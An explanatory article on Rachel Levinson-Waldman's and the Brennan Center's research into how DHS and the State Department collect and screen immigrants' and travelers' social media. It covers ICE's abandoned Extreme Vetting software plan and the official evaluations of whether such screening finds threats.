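# Rachel Levinson-Waldman on Homeland Security's Social Media Vetting of Immigrants and Travelers

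## Levinson-Waldman's work and the government's collection of social media

Rachel Levinson-Waldman is an American lawyer who directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. According to *Rachel Levinson-Waldman*, her profile at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, she was previously a trial attorney in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, then counsel to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), where she worked on academic freedom and the First Amendment. Her publications, listed on the Brennan Center's page *Rachel Levinson-Waldman*, include a 2013 report on how the government keeps and shares Americans' data, law review articles on police use of social media, and a 2019 report on the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that remains her fullest treatment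 of the subject.

Vetting means checking a person's background to decide whether they may enter or stay in the country. The State Department issues visas through its consulates abroad, and DHS does most of the rest of the work through three agencies: Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens people entering the country, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards, citizenship and asylum, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates, arrests and deports. Over the past decade, both departments have added social media to these checks. They usually start from a person's social media identifier, or handle, which is their username on a platform.

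Levinson-Waldman and her co-authors argue that the government collects social media on a vast scale and describes the practice so obscurely that outsiders cannot judge it. They also argue that officials have never shown that it works, and point to the disappointing results of DHS's own trials. Finally, they argue that it does harm, because people who expect officials to read their posts will hold back lawful speech, and vague standards leave officers free to discriminate by religion or politics. Government documents can establish the scale and obscurity of the collection, but showing whether it works requires evidence of its results, and showing harm requires evidence of how people behave.

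### The documents behind the 2019 report

In *Social Media Monitoring*, Patel, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues (2019) set out to map what DHS collects, how it uses the material and who else receives it. Levinson-Waldman wrote the report with Sophia DenUyl, Raya Koreh and Faiza Patel, then co-director of the program, and they updated it in March 2020. In an op-ed for The Hill, which Common Dreams also ran as *How ICE and Other DHS Agencies Mine Social Media* (2019), one of the four wrote that they had reviewed more than 150 government documents.

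Much of the source material consists of two kinds of documents that federal law requires agencies to produce, both explained in the notes to the Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*. A privacy impact assessment is a published account of how a system handles personal information. DHS must issue one for each new system and update it when a revision affects that information, so a program often has several versions, and readers can date a change by comparing them. A system of records notice covers any set of files that officials search by name or another personal identifier. DHS must state in the notice what it collects, from whom, for what purpose and with whom it shares the results. *Social Media Monitoring* also draws on contracts, departmental handbooks, press reports and records that DHS released under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government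 files.

Documents of this kind are good evidence of what officials may do and where data may go, but weaker evidence of what officers do on an ordinary day. Patel and colleagues found no public document that explained which posts CBP would treat as a sign of a national security threat, and none on the accuracy of the risk assessments it gives travelers. Officers may also not follow written safeguards. In December 2018 the DHS inspector general reported that CBP officers who searched travelers' devices had often failed to document the searches properly, and had consistently failed to disconnect phones from the network first. An assessment may also list a capability that an agency seldom uses. Patel and colleagues mostly allow for these limits by qualifying their statements about practice with "likely" or "it appears".

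Even so, they said little about fake accounts. They knew that a technique called "masked monitoring" let CBP officers get around the rule requiring official DHS accounts, but the conditions for using it were secret. The Brennan Center had requested records from DHS in 2018, and it sued in 2020. The suit produced over 3,000 pages, according to the Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal Widespread Use of Fake Social Media Accounts by DHS* (2023). They included 35 templates, the forms that a DHS agency submits to the department's privacy office for approval before using social media for a given purpose. Fourteen let officers hide their DHS affiliation, and 12 of those explicitly permit fake accounts, as Suzanne Smalley reported in The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets*. The true number may be higher, because DHS blacked out parts of the documents.

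DHS replied that it is committed to privacy and civil liberties, and that its tools support investigations of crimes such as trafficking and terrorism. That is a reasonable answer for ICE's undercover agents, who may have to pose as criminals to approach a smuggling ring. It is less convincing for the masked monitoring template, which also mentions "operational awareness", a much looser purpose. The lawsuit produced documents confirming what had only been suspected about the rules. It did not reveal how many people DHS watches this way, because a template authorizes a practice but doesn't include the number of accounts or targets.

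CBP has since gone further with "masked engagement", a program that lets officers assume false identities and interact with people in private online spaces. The journalist Ken Klippenstein published leaked documents on the program in February 2026. Levinson-Waldman told his Substack newsletter that the expansion was "cause for real concern", and Raw Story's *ICE's 'insidious' new program leaves security expert rattled* later quoted the remark.

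### The path of one handle

A person abroad who applies for a temporary work visa must enter every handle they used in the previous five years on the social media platforms listed in the State Department's online form. The form listed 20 platforms when the rule began in 2019, including Facebook, Reddit, Russia's Vkontakte and China's Sina Weibo. The department does not ask for passwords. It stores the answers in the Consular Consolidated Database, its repository of visa records.

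The handle then reaches DHS through CBP's Automated Targeting System, which takes in the contents of the State Department's database. The system compares travelers' and applicants' data with other records and flags people for review. Levinson-Waldman and Naz Balkam write in the Brennan Center's *The Government's Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025) that it screens the identifiers for "derogatory" information that might bear on the visa. CBP also uses the system to give each traveler a risk assessment, which affects how closely officers question that person at the border. DHS has exempted the system from the Privacy Act's requirement that such records be accurate, relevant, timely and complete.

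A State Department consular officer decides the case, even when the system has flagged it. When the department introduced the 2019 rule, it promised not to use social media handles to refuse visas on grounds such as religion or political views. Patel and colleagues thought the promise was easy to evade, since an officer who disliked a post could cite something else in the file. They presented this as a risk created by the officer's discretion and did not cite a case in which it had happened.

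The government repeatedly checks people after they receive a visa or other immigration status, a practice known as continuous vetting. CBP's National Targeting Center screens everyone who plans to travel to the United States, using social media among other sources. If a visa holder later applies to USCIS for a green card, another DHS program, called Continuous Immigration Vetting, begins. It can also begin when new derogatory information turns up in a government database. The Automated Targeting System looks for matches and passes them to ATLAS, which applies automated rules to identify possible national security risks. This process can lead to deportation or, for an immigrant who has become a citizen, loss of citizenship.

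DHS keeps most of what enters the Automated Targeting System for 15 years, even when the database it came from has a shorter limit. Visa-waiver applications have a three-year limit in their original system. The copy kept longest is in the Alien File, the official record of a person's immigration history, which may include social media handles and search results. USCIS keeps that file until 100 years after the person's birth, so the record of a student who applies at 20 will last another 80 years, even if the student later gets a green card or becomes a citizen.

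### How the collection grew

The State Department's rules have affected the most people. In May 2017 the department began to require social media handles from some visa applicants, an estimated 65,000 a year. In April 2019 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal forms before agencies may use them, approved the same requirement for nearly all visa applicants, whom the department estimated at about 15 million a year. Levinson-Waldman and Balkam put applicants for temporary visas alone at about 14 million. The requirement has remained in place as the presidency passed from Trump to Biden and back, and it has survived a First Amendment lawsuit in which the Brennan Center took part.

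In 2025 the State Department began asking some visa applicants for access to their social media accounts as well as their account names. *DOS Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2025), from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), describes the first step. On June 18 the department announced that it would instruct student and exchange applicants to set their accounts to public. In 2019 it had told consular officers to respect applicants' privacy settings. The department also sent consulates a cable telling officers to look for "hostility" toward American culture, government or founding principles, and for a history of political activism.

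By early 2026 the instruction also covered skilled workers on H-1B visas, and on March 30 the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended it to fiancés, religious workers and crime victims, among others. The latest expansion took effect on October 1, 2026, and added foreign journalists, Canadian and Mexican professionals who work in the country under the North American trade agreement, and those professionals' dependents. In the September update announcing this, the State Department called every visa decision a national security decision and a visa a privilege. A spokesperson had given Reuters a fuller defense in August, published in The Express Tribune as *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026), saying that officers use a variety of methods to prevent fraud and to make sure that visitors will obey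 US law and pose no threat. These aims are hard to fault, but the statement leaves open whether reading applicants' posts serves them.

DHS has had more difficulty requiring social media handles on its own forms. Since December 2016, CBP has asked visa-waiver travelers for their handles on ESTA, their online travel application, but answering is optional. These travelers are citizens of now 42 countries, mostly European, who may visit for up to 90 days without a visa. DHS has repeatedly tried to require an answer. In April 2021, OMB rejected a department-wide plan because DHS had not shown its "practical utility", a legal test that requires actual, not merely theoretical, usefulness. In May 2023, after another OMB review, CBP dropped a second plan to make the ESTA question mandatory.

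CBP announced a third attempt on December 10, 2025, citing a January 2025 executive order on vetting. The plan would require five years of social media from every ESTA applicant. The Brennan Center (2026) said it would affect roughly 14.5 million people a year, and objected that CBP had justified it in even less detail than before. A year later, it is still a proposal. For *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, van der Velde (2026) searched the Federal Register and OMB's records on December 3, 2026, and found no sign of the second public notice that normally precedes approval. CBP's own website still described the question as optional. A CBP official told a travel conference in May that a narrower version was under discussion, in which how much a visitor must disclose would depend on their other answers.

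In March 2025, USCIS proposed collecting social media handles from people applying for citizenship, green cards, asylum and other benefits. This would affect about 3.6 million people a year, nearly 3.4 million of whom already live in the United States. OMB approved the plan on February 11, 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS proposes to collect social media identifiers on certain forms*. The approval is a "generic clearance", so USCIS doesn't have to justify the question separately for each form. Papers, Please!'s *OMB gives blanket approval for USCIS social media surveillance* (2026) describes the approval as also covering visas and visa-free entry. That description seems too broad, because USCIS's *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s)* (2025) lists only nine forms, all of them USCIS's own, and the visa-waiver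 question was still optional in December.

### Relatives and other US citizens

The USCIS plan also covers people who have not applied for anything. In their July 2025 Brennan Center brief, seven months before the approval, Levinson-Waldman and Balkam warned that the plan would extend the government's "surveillance dragnet" to visa holders' and travelers' "U.S. citizen contacts". As they read it, many applicants would have to list the social media handles of close relatives, including citizen parents, children, spouses and former spouses, and DHS would keep those too. In its formal comments that October, the Brennan Center (2025) described this more cautiously, as a requirement that applies only in some circumstances.

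Citizens' information can enter the government's files even if no form names them. An officer who checks a visa-waiver applicant's account may also read posts by people who interacted with the applicant, even if the applicant didn't invite the interaction, and may keep whatever seems relevant to the decision. CBP uses "link analysis" to trace an applicant's friends and followers, and then those people's contacts. At the border, officers may search any traveler's phone without a warrant. They searched the devices of 8,503 travelers in fiscal year 2015 and 30,200 in 2017, and ABC News reported that about a fifth of the searches involved Americans. CBP must admit a citizen who refuses to unlock a phone, but it may hold on to the phone.

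The most concrete case in the 2019 report is a CBP list from January of that year, which NBC San Diego published. It showed 59 people connected to the migrant caravans then heading north through Mexico, including organizers and journalists. It identified 40 of them as US citizens, 28 of whom had alerts against their names. CBP had taken several of the photographs from social media profiles, and it described three Americans as administrators of a Facebook page supporting the caravan. The list shows CBP using social media to single out Americans who had taken up a political cause, but CBP drew it up while tracking the caravans, not vetting visas, so it does not show that a relative's handle led to trouble.

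## ICE's plan to score immigrants by software, and the tools it bought later

In June 2017, ICE began looking for a contractor to build software that would gather information about immigrants and evaluate them. It named the project the Extreme Vetting Initiative, after a promise from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The next month it presented the plan to technology companies at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, and so many wanted to attend that it added a second day. IBM, Deloitte and LexisNexis were among those that signed in, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump’s “Extreme Vetting” Program* (2017), which published ICE's handouts. ICE never got the software, so the handouts are evidence only of what it wanted.

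### What ICE asked for

ICE already screened temporary visa applications with a computer system called PATRIOT, which takes applications from the State Department and checks them against the records in CBP's Automated Targeting System. It returns a green or red light, depending on whether DHS holds potentially derogatory information about the applicant, and agents review what it finds, according to ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Presentation* (2017). (HSI is Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch.) PATRIOT can find only what officials have already recorded, and ICE wanted the new software to work out things that nobody had recorded.

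The software was to draw on law enforcement databases, other government systems and almost anything public on the internet, including blogs, academic websites, conferences, press reports, Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. One vendor pointed out that Facebook had closed the interface through which outside programs read its data, and asked whether ICE had mentioned the site only as an example. ICE replied that the contractor would have to find ways to use public information on Facebook too.

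The software was to use all this to estimate how likely an applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society", how well they could contribute to national interests, and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts after arriving. ICE took this language from Trump's first travel ban, the January 2017 order that barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries. The order that replaced it in March left out the phrase about positive contributions, but ICE was still using it in June.

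ICE expected the system to make "determinations via automation" about whether the data it found were "actionable", and to keep reviewing visitors for changes in their "risk profile" after they entered the country. The contractor also had to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017) gives the number of records as over 1.5 million a year, so the minimum was about one lead for every 150 records.

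ICE may have based the quota on its existing workload. Its counterterrorism unit was already reviewing more than a million leads a year on possible visa violators and sending about 8,400 cases to field offices, and the quota of 10,000 is about a fifth higher. Many of those leads could have been people who had overstayed their visas, which software can check against travel records. Critics took the quota as proof that ICE cared more about quantity than quality, and a minimum does give a contractor reason to find 10,000 people whether or not that many deserve investigation.

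When General Dynamics asked whether the program would cover green card holders as well as temporary visitors, ICE put off answering. Another vendor warned that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had shut down a similar FBI effort. ICE expected less trouble with a program aimed at noncitizens, and told the companies, "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't."

### The two letters and the problem of proxies

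In separate letters on November 16, 2017, 56 civil society groups and 54 technology experts urged Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, to drop the plan. Levinson-Waldman helped organize both letters, according to The Daily Beast. The Center for Media Justice and other advocacy groups also urged the companies that had attended ICE's presentations to reject the contract publicly, and used an online petition to press IBM to explain its position, according to Common Dreams (2017). On November 16, ICE officials also described the program to another group of contractors. They had renamed it the Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative, but its goal was unchanged, according to ProPublica's *Extreme digital vetting of visitors to the U.S. moves forward* (2017). A spokeswoman stressed that ICE had only asked for information and had not started building anything.

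The letters' main objection is about how such software learns. A machine-learning program learns to predict an outcome from past cases where the outcome is known. A bank can train one on old loans because it knows which borrowers repaid. ICE had such successes in mind when it told vendors that private industry already used this kind of analysis to find risks.

No one keeps a record of which past immigrants contributed positively to society. American law doesn't define such a contribution, as the civil society groups pointed out in their letter, published by the Brennan Center (2017). The experts concluded that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE had listed. A developer would therefore have to choose a measurable proxy for the trait, such as income or the tone of a person's posts. The program might predict the proxy quite accurately, but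 if the proxy were income, the developer rather than Congress would have decided that high earners contribute more.

Terrorist intent is hard to predict for a different reason. An attack can be defined, but attacks by immigrants are so rare that a program would have very few examples to learn from and would flag a great many harmless people.

To illustrate both problems, Levinson-Waldman told The Daily Beast that an algorithm built to find witches would end in the Salem witch trials and sweep up "people who have cats and brooms". The comparison fits predicting positive contributions better than it fits predicting terrorism. Salem had no witches, so the accusers could go only by what they associated with witchcraft, and nobody could show them that they were wrong. Terrorists do exist, and investigators sometimes confirm that they were right about one, so the program would have some examples,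 though having so few is still a serious problem.

### Whether the proxies would discriminate

The groups called the initiative "tailor-made for discrimination". They pointed to the source of ICE's criteria and to Trump's statement in a 2016 debate that his proposed ban on Muslim immigration had "morphed" into extreme vetting. They feared that a vague standard inside a secret formula might let the government exclude people by religion if it could no longer do so openly.

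Posey and Levinson-Waldman (2018) described a historical precedent for this fear in an essay for the Brennan Center, where Erica Posey was a research associate. In 1890 the census office counted immigrants with new electric tabulating machines. Francis Walker, who had directed the census 20 years earlier, wanted severe limits on immigration. He used the results to support the theory of "race suicide", which held that native-born Americans would have fewer children as more immigrants came to work. Nothing in the essay suggests that the machines counted badly, so the precedent is a warning about the prejudiced use of accurate data as much as about faulty software.

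Another of their examples is closer to ICE's plan. The ACLU of Massachusetts found that Boston police had used a program called Geofeedia to track common Arabic words as a proxy for danger, which singled out the city's Muslims. The essay is less convincing where it warns that automated tools may soon make final decisions about people's lives. ICE's papers do refer to automated determinations, but these concerned whether information was worth acting on, and a consular officer would still have decided whether to grant a visa.

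A leaked CBP document suggests which proxies officials might choose. The agency's intelligence office drafted *Demographic Profile of Perpetrators of Terrorist Attacks in the United States* (2018) in January 2018, and Foreign Policy magazine obtained and published it. It covers 29 people who carried out 25 attacks between October 2001 and December 2017. CBP included only attackers it believed were driven by radical Sunni Islamist militancy, so any profile it drew from them would describe Sunni Muslims. The ACLU rightly called this circular. CBP also did not compare the attackers with people of similar backgrounds who had attacked no one, apart from one figure on religious conversion, where it found almost no difference.

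CBP cautioned that traits such as age and national origin "are not determinative", but then described the attackers' common demographics as a baseline for identifying "at-risk persons" and recommended evaluating people of interest over the long term. Its numbers give little support to screening by origin at the border, since 14 of the 29 attackers were born in the United States and nine of the 14 who had immigrated arrived before they turned 18.

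CBP saw the long gap between arrival and attack as a reason to keep checking people. RAND, a research institute, found a similar gap among 178 people involved in jihadist plots and attacks since September 11, 2001. Of these people, 87 percent had lived in the country for a long time. RAND concluded that nationality is a poor predictor of terrorism, and that even the most rigorous vetting of new arrivals cannot identify people who radicalize later.

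A CBP spokesperson said the document was an early draft that the agency had since revised. DHS later said no final version existed, according to American Oversight's *FOIA Number* (2019). The draft makes the discrimination argument more plausible, because officials used religion and origin to describe a likely terrorist. But human analysts at a different agency wrote it, and nothing in it shows that ICE meant to build the same profile into its software.

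### What ICE gave up in 2018

In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement. An ICE official told the newspaper that the agency had found no "out-of-the-box" software that could provide the quality of monitoring it wanted, according to Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). ICE spokeswoman Carissa Cutrell said the program had "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract", according to IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request*.

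Neither explanation was a concession to the critics. Sharma (2019) noted in *The National Vetting Enterprise* that DHS never acknowledged the objections from technologists, rights groups and members of Congress. The critics' campaign may have influenced the decision, but the reason ICE gave was that the product didn't exist.

After ICE dropped the plan, Levinson-Waldman asked the Post whether the agency had realized only that the software did not exist yet, or also that the idea rested on "a complete fantasy". If the missing software was the only problem ICE saw, it could revive the plan once vendors had something better to sell. She was more definite in the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018), which called the task impossible for any program.

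That August, ICE awarded the contract to General Dynamics, the company that had asked about green card holders. Sharma gives its value as $113 million. The contract paid for 180 analysts, with training and management, to screen the social media of people DHS had already identified as leads. According to Muslim Advocates' *Extreme Vetting Initiative FOIA*, ICE said it would not use automated search tools to generate leads. Cutrell said ICE would not vet people continuously under the new contract.

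ICE had therefore given up scoring people's characters and, for the time being, finding suspects by algorithm. It still read immigrants' social media and was now paying more people to do it. PATRIOT still issued its red and green lights. The broader policy of continuous vetting also continued, because Trump had ordered repeated screening of immigrants and visitors that February and set up a National Vetting Center to coordinate it.

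### How automated monitoring returned

Levinson-Waldman did not expect the labor contract to settle the matter. In the spring of 2018 she said it was "inevitable" that the government would want an algorithm to process all the social media data it was collecting, according to Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU of Massachusetts. In 2022 the Brennan Center sued for records on the companies that sell monitoring tools to the government.

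By 2025 officials were talking openly about automated screening. In March, Axios reported that the State Department had started "Catch and Revoke", an effort to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders with AI and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Senior officials described the program to Axios, which is good evidence of what they intended, but their description left unclear how the software would distinguish support for Hamas from criticism of Israel, or how carefully a person would check its results. Labor unions have since gone to court to challenge the government's monitoring of visa holders.

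In October 2025 The Lever reported that ICE had also signed a $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs, which advertises that it analyzes more than 8 billion posts a day. That figure is the company's own claim, and even if it is correct, it does not measure how often the software picks out the right posts. DHS confirmed that it has social media tools by listing them in its January 2026 inventory of AI uses, but the listing is not evidence that they work.

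Also in 2025, ICE asked companies for information about supplying contractors to monitor social media around the clock, as Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes. Like the 2017 papers, the request shows only what ICE hoped to do, but the new plan is more realistic in one respect. Finding posts for a person to read is easier for software than predicting what someone will contribute to society, since the reader can check whether a post really contains a threat. Language software has also improved enormously since 2017, so ICE's old complaint about quality carries less weight. The objection about definitions is as strong as it was, because even if a program reads Arabic perfectly, someone must still decide what counts as supporting terrorism or as hostility toward the United States.

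The newest disclosure concerns ICE's critics more than visa holders. On December 1, 2026, The Christian Science Monitor published an investigation with the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, into ICE's plan to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. ICE has sought contractors to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE" across platforms including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, according to Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026). MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) traces the plan to a 36-page DHS document from 2025. The document also lets contractors write psychological profiles, locate users and recover deleted messages.

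ICE says its purpose is to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its lawful work. Looking for threats against officers is ordinary policing, but a negative reference to ICE is usually just an opinion. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the Monitor that ICE appeared to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people whose views it dislikes, in a comment reproduced in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* that the document also includes advice that users can opt out by not posting. The document authorizes a great deal, but it does not prove that contractors have profiled anyone or recovered any deleted messages.

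In 2017, Levinson-Waldman warned ProPublica that agencies adopt surveillance tools for national security abroad and then bring them home, where their use will "expand and expand". The 2026 plan fits her prediction of expansion, since it covers Americans who have no connection to a visa. It is weaker evidence that the tools spread the way she described, because ICE justified the monitoring as a way to keep its own operations safe and did not simply extend a visa program.

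The case for monitoring visa holders is easier to make. Claude Arnold, a former ICE special agent, told ProPublica that some potential threats come from countries such as Iraq and Syria, which share little intelligence with the United States, so officials have few other records to check. Social media could fill part of that gap. In a memo included in the Knight Institute's *Results from CTCEU Re-Vetting Initiative* (2017), ICE also lists "success stories" from checking visa holders again and reading their public posts. But the memo gives little detail on how many people ICE checked to find them, and it doesn't separate the results of the two methods, so readers can't tell what social media added. At the November 2017 conference, Louis Rodi, who helped run the ICE program, acknowledged that social media alone had not yet turned up anything that would bar someone from getting a visa, but said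 that "the day may come".

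## Evaluations of whether the screening finds threats

When Rodi said that, DHS had been testing social media screening for about three years. USCIS began pilots on small groups of would-be immigrants in 2014, according to The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some 'Extreme Vetting' of Muslims Before Trump*. DHS expanded the tests after Tashfeen Malik and her husband killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, on December 2, 2015. News reports claimed that Malik had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in public Facebook posts, and 25 senators asked DHS to check visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. The reports were wrong, as two Brennan Center staff members pointed out in Defense One's *Vetting Foreigners' Facebook Feeds Won't Make Americans Safer*. Malik had sent private messages, which officials reading her public posts would not have seen.

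### The pilots and the 2017 audit

Patel and colleagues count five pilot programs run by USCIS in 2016 and one run by ICE. The fullest public account is *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General that describes three of these pilots.

In the earliest pilot, which began in December 2015, USCIS used an automated tool to search for refugee applicants' social media accounts and see whether they held anything useful for deciding cases. It concluded that the applicants had little presence on the platforms the tool could reach. In April 2016, USCIS asked another group of applicants to volunteer their usernames, then searched both by hand and with a tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The tool did not always return the right person's account, and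 USCIS decided that searching by hand worked better. ICE's pilot began in August 2016 and tested whether software could screen visa applicants and then keep monitoring them.

The inspector general set out to assess DHS's policies and progress, but found that the pilots lacked proper measures of success and focused the audit on that. USCIS rejected the DARPA tool for its low "match confidence" without deciding how much confidence would have been enough. ICE had listed things to measure but had no plan for using them to judge the program. The inspector general warned that DHS was planning department-wide screening based on pilots from which it could learn little.

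USCIS chose to run its refugee pilot as an "open-ended exploration with very flexible research parameters", as it wrote in a review of the pilot that is among the papers it released to the ACLU (USCIS 2020). That is a sensible way to start when nobody knows what there is to find, but it cannot justify a permanent program. USCIS blacked out nearly all of its findings in those papers, so outsiders cannot evaluate the screening themselves.

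The audit therefore shows that DHS didn't know whether the screening worked, not that the screening failed. DHS accepted the inspector general's one recommendation, to set measurable standards. It also pointed to an independent assessment of screening tools, but the inspector general received it in January 2017, too late to consider it in the audit.

### What USCIS learned from its own screening

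USCIS assessed its screening more directly in a brief for the incoming Trump administration at the end of 2016, which Patel and colleagues quote. It had screened about 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 applicants for other immigration benefits, and had found social media helpful in only "a small number of cases", where it gave officers further questions to ask. Officers struggled to match accounts to people. Even with the right account, they often could not tell whether a post was genuine, what it meant or whether it pointed to fraud or danger. USCIS added that mass screening took officers away from the more targeted checks they were trained to do.

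According to the brief, in three of the four programs for vetting refugees, social media accounts showed no "clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other security checks had marked as potential threats. If those checks were right, reading the applicants' posts would have missed real threats. But the applicants may have been harmless, and the quoted passages don't give the number of people involved.

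Another result is weaker evidence than critics have suggested. USCIS reviewed the 1,500 benefit cases and found that it had denied none of them "solely or primarily" because of social media. Five senators cited this as a sign that the screening was ineffective, in a letter to the secretaries of state and homeland security published by Senator Markey's office (2025). But because anyone can fake or alter public posts, USCIS's rules forbade officers to deny a benefit solely because of them. There would therefore have been no denials based on posts alone, however useful the posts were.

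A USCIS tally provides a rare figure for how often the screening finds something. Reviewers found "derogatory" information in 17 cases, possibly found it in eight and found none in 2,474, a hit rate of 0.7 percent, or 1 percent with the doubtful cases. The tally is in a court file that also contains *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services/Refugee/Social Media Vetting Expansion*, a memo by DHS's intelligence chief and the director of USCIS, Taylor and Rodríguez (2016). The page has no date, and USCIS blacked out which group it covers. USCIS also used "derogatory" broadly. Its examples in draft guidance from 2017 included a username that refers to violence and evidence of marriage fraud, so far fewer than 17 of the cases may have involved security threats.

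The screening was expensive for what it produced. In 2016 USCIS had 20 full-time staff reading social media at a cost of about $3 million a year, according to The Daily Beast. Staffing cost about $48.70 per refugee application, nearly three times as much as for an FBI name or fingerprint check. Police and intelligence files are meant to alert officials to a problem, but someone has to read a Facebook page to learn whether it matters. Facebook's technical restrictions had also kept every commercial tool USCIS tested from extracting much useful information.

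Levinson-Waldman told The Daily Beast that the documents disproved the idea that "wide-scale automated social media analysis is useful". The documents do support that conclusion about the tools of 2016. She accepted that social media would sometimes hold relevant information, but asked what it takes to get it and "what's the ratio of correctly interpreting it to not correctly interpreting it". Those questions apply to any tool, and DHS has never published the ratio.

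### The 2021 rejection and the unreleased review

The next judgment came in April 2021, when OMB, the White House budget office, rejected DHS's department-wide plan for lack of practical utility. By then, DHS had had more than six years since USCIS's first pilots to gather evidence. But OMB ruled on the case DHS had made and did not test the screening itself.

USCIS revived part of the plan in 2025. According to *Government Scrutiny, Digital Footprint, and Social Media*, a guide from NAFSA, an association of international educators, USCIS said it needed the information to comply with Trump's executive order on vetting. Complying with an order is a legal reason to collect information but isn't evidence that the information is useful, so OMB's approval in 2026 doesn't show that the problem OMB identified in 2021 has been solved.

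On his first day in office, President Biden also ordered the State Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to conduct a full review of the use of social media handles in visa vetting, including whether it worked. They were supposed to report within 120 days, as the Knight First Amendment Institute (2022) noted when it sued for the records. They finished in October 2021, but the administration refused to release the report and kept the handle requirement.

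The most important finding came from the National Counterterrorism Center, which helps check applicants against intelligence records. It concluded from its own screening statistics that social media handles had "very little impact" on accuracy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. In an April 2021 email, an intelligence official worried that this wording would make the handles look useless and noted that outside groups were planning to obtain the report. Officials then discussed "recrafting the language".

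The Knight Institute called the policy "totally ineffective", which goes further than the evidence. The center found that handles added very little to its screening systems, rather than nothing, and it did not measure what a consular officer might learn by reading an applicant's posts. But according to Senator Markey's office, The New York Times reported in 2023 that a senior administration official had agreed that the data had yet to help identify terrorists among visa applicants. That admission is broader, though the official was anonymous.

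Other parts of the review are still unclear. Emails obtained by the Knight First Amendment Institute show that USCIS declined to answer two of the questions it was asked, and the government blacked out the rest of the exchange. The lawsuit was still open in September 2025, when the government filed a status report listed on the institute's website. In June 2025 the five senators wrote that, as far as they knew, neither department had ever released an analysis proving that the screening worked. They asked for every study done since December 2015.

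### The case that screening helps

A program that nobody has measured properly may still work. The pilots are also a decade old. Officers then had trouble finding applicants' accounts, but most visa applicants must now list their handles, and many must make their profiles public. The State Department (2025) has also tried to deal with the problem of context, telling consular officers in a June 2025 cable on student visas that local staff could explain their country's social media environment and help judge whether an applicant was credible. Officers reading Syrian refugees' posts in 2016 may not have had such help.

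Some benefits would not appear in any public count. A would-be attacker who fears the check may never apply, and officials may classify the cases in which a post exposed someone. Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of results, because the National Counterterrorism Center works with classified records and still saw little benefit. Deterrence is harder to rule out, though it depends on applicants telling the truth. The conservative Heritage Foundation accepts that social media contains information useful to the authorities, but its paper *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* points out that a terrorist can leave the incriminating account off the list, while honest applicants give officials a mass of material to sort through. An omission could still help the government later if officials discover the account and can show that the person lied.

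Screening looks most useful for checking what applicants say about themselves. The USCIS guidance filed with the memo by Taylor and Rodríguez gives the example of an applicant who testifies that he has never used a weapon, but whose profile shows him firing one. The officer must put the contradiction to him and consider his explanation before deciding. The officer doesn't have to predict anything, and the applicant can clear up a mistake. Posts may likewise expose a sham marriage or an invented job. This is a good argument for looking at an account when a case already raises a question, which is the main use of social media in the guidance, but a weaker one for screening every applicant.

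There are few public examples of success, and the closest are ICE's ambiguous "success stories" from 2017. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist who studies terrorism risk, told The Daily Beast that a turn toward violence might show online as a desire for vengeance after a personal affront. But she had also found almost no research on what distinguishes potential terrorists from other people.

### What software and people misread

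Patel and colleagues also argued that software could not interpret posts reliably. They cited tests in which language tools were 70 to 80 percent accurate and tools that judge whether a post's tone is positive or negative were 65 to 71 percent accurate. In one experiment, a program mistook English posts by Black users for Danish with 99.9 percent confidence.

In such tests, researchers have people label a set of posts, for example as hateful or harmless, and measure accuracy by how often the program chooses the same label. At 80 percent accuracy, the program disagrees with the labelers on about one post in five. The labelers may also be wrong, and they usually don't know what the writer meant or went on to do. A letter to DHS from the Brennan Center (2021) and other groups gave a similar figure, an error rate of 20 to 30 percent for the best tools. Its sources include studies of how well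 software distinguishes profanity from hate speech and identifies racist tweets. These tasks differ from finding terrorists, and the scores could be higher or lower on visa applicants' posts.

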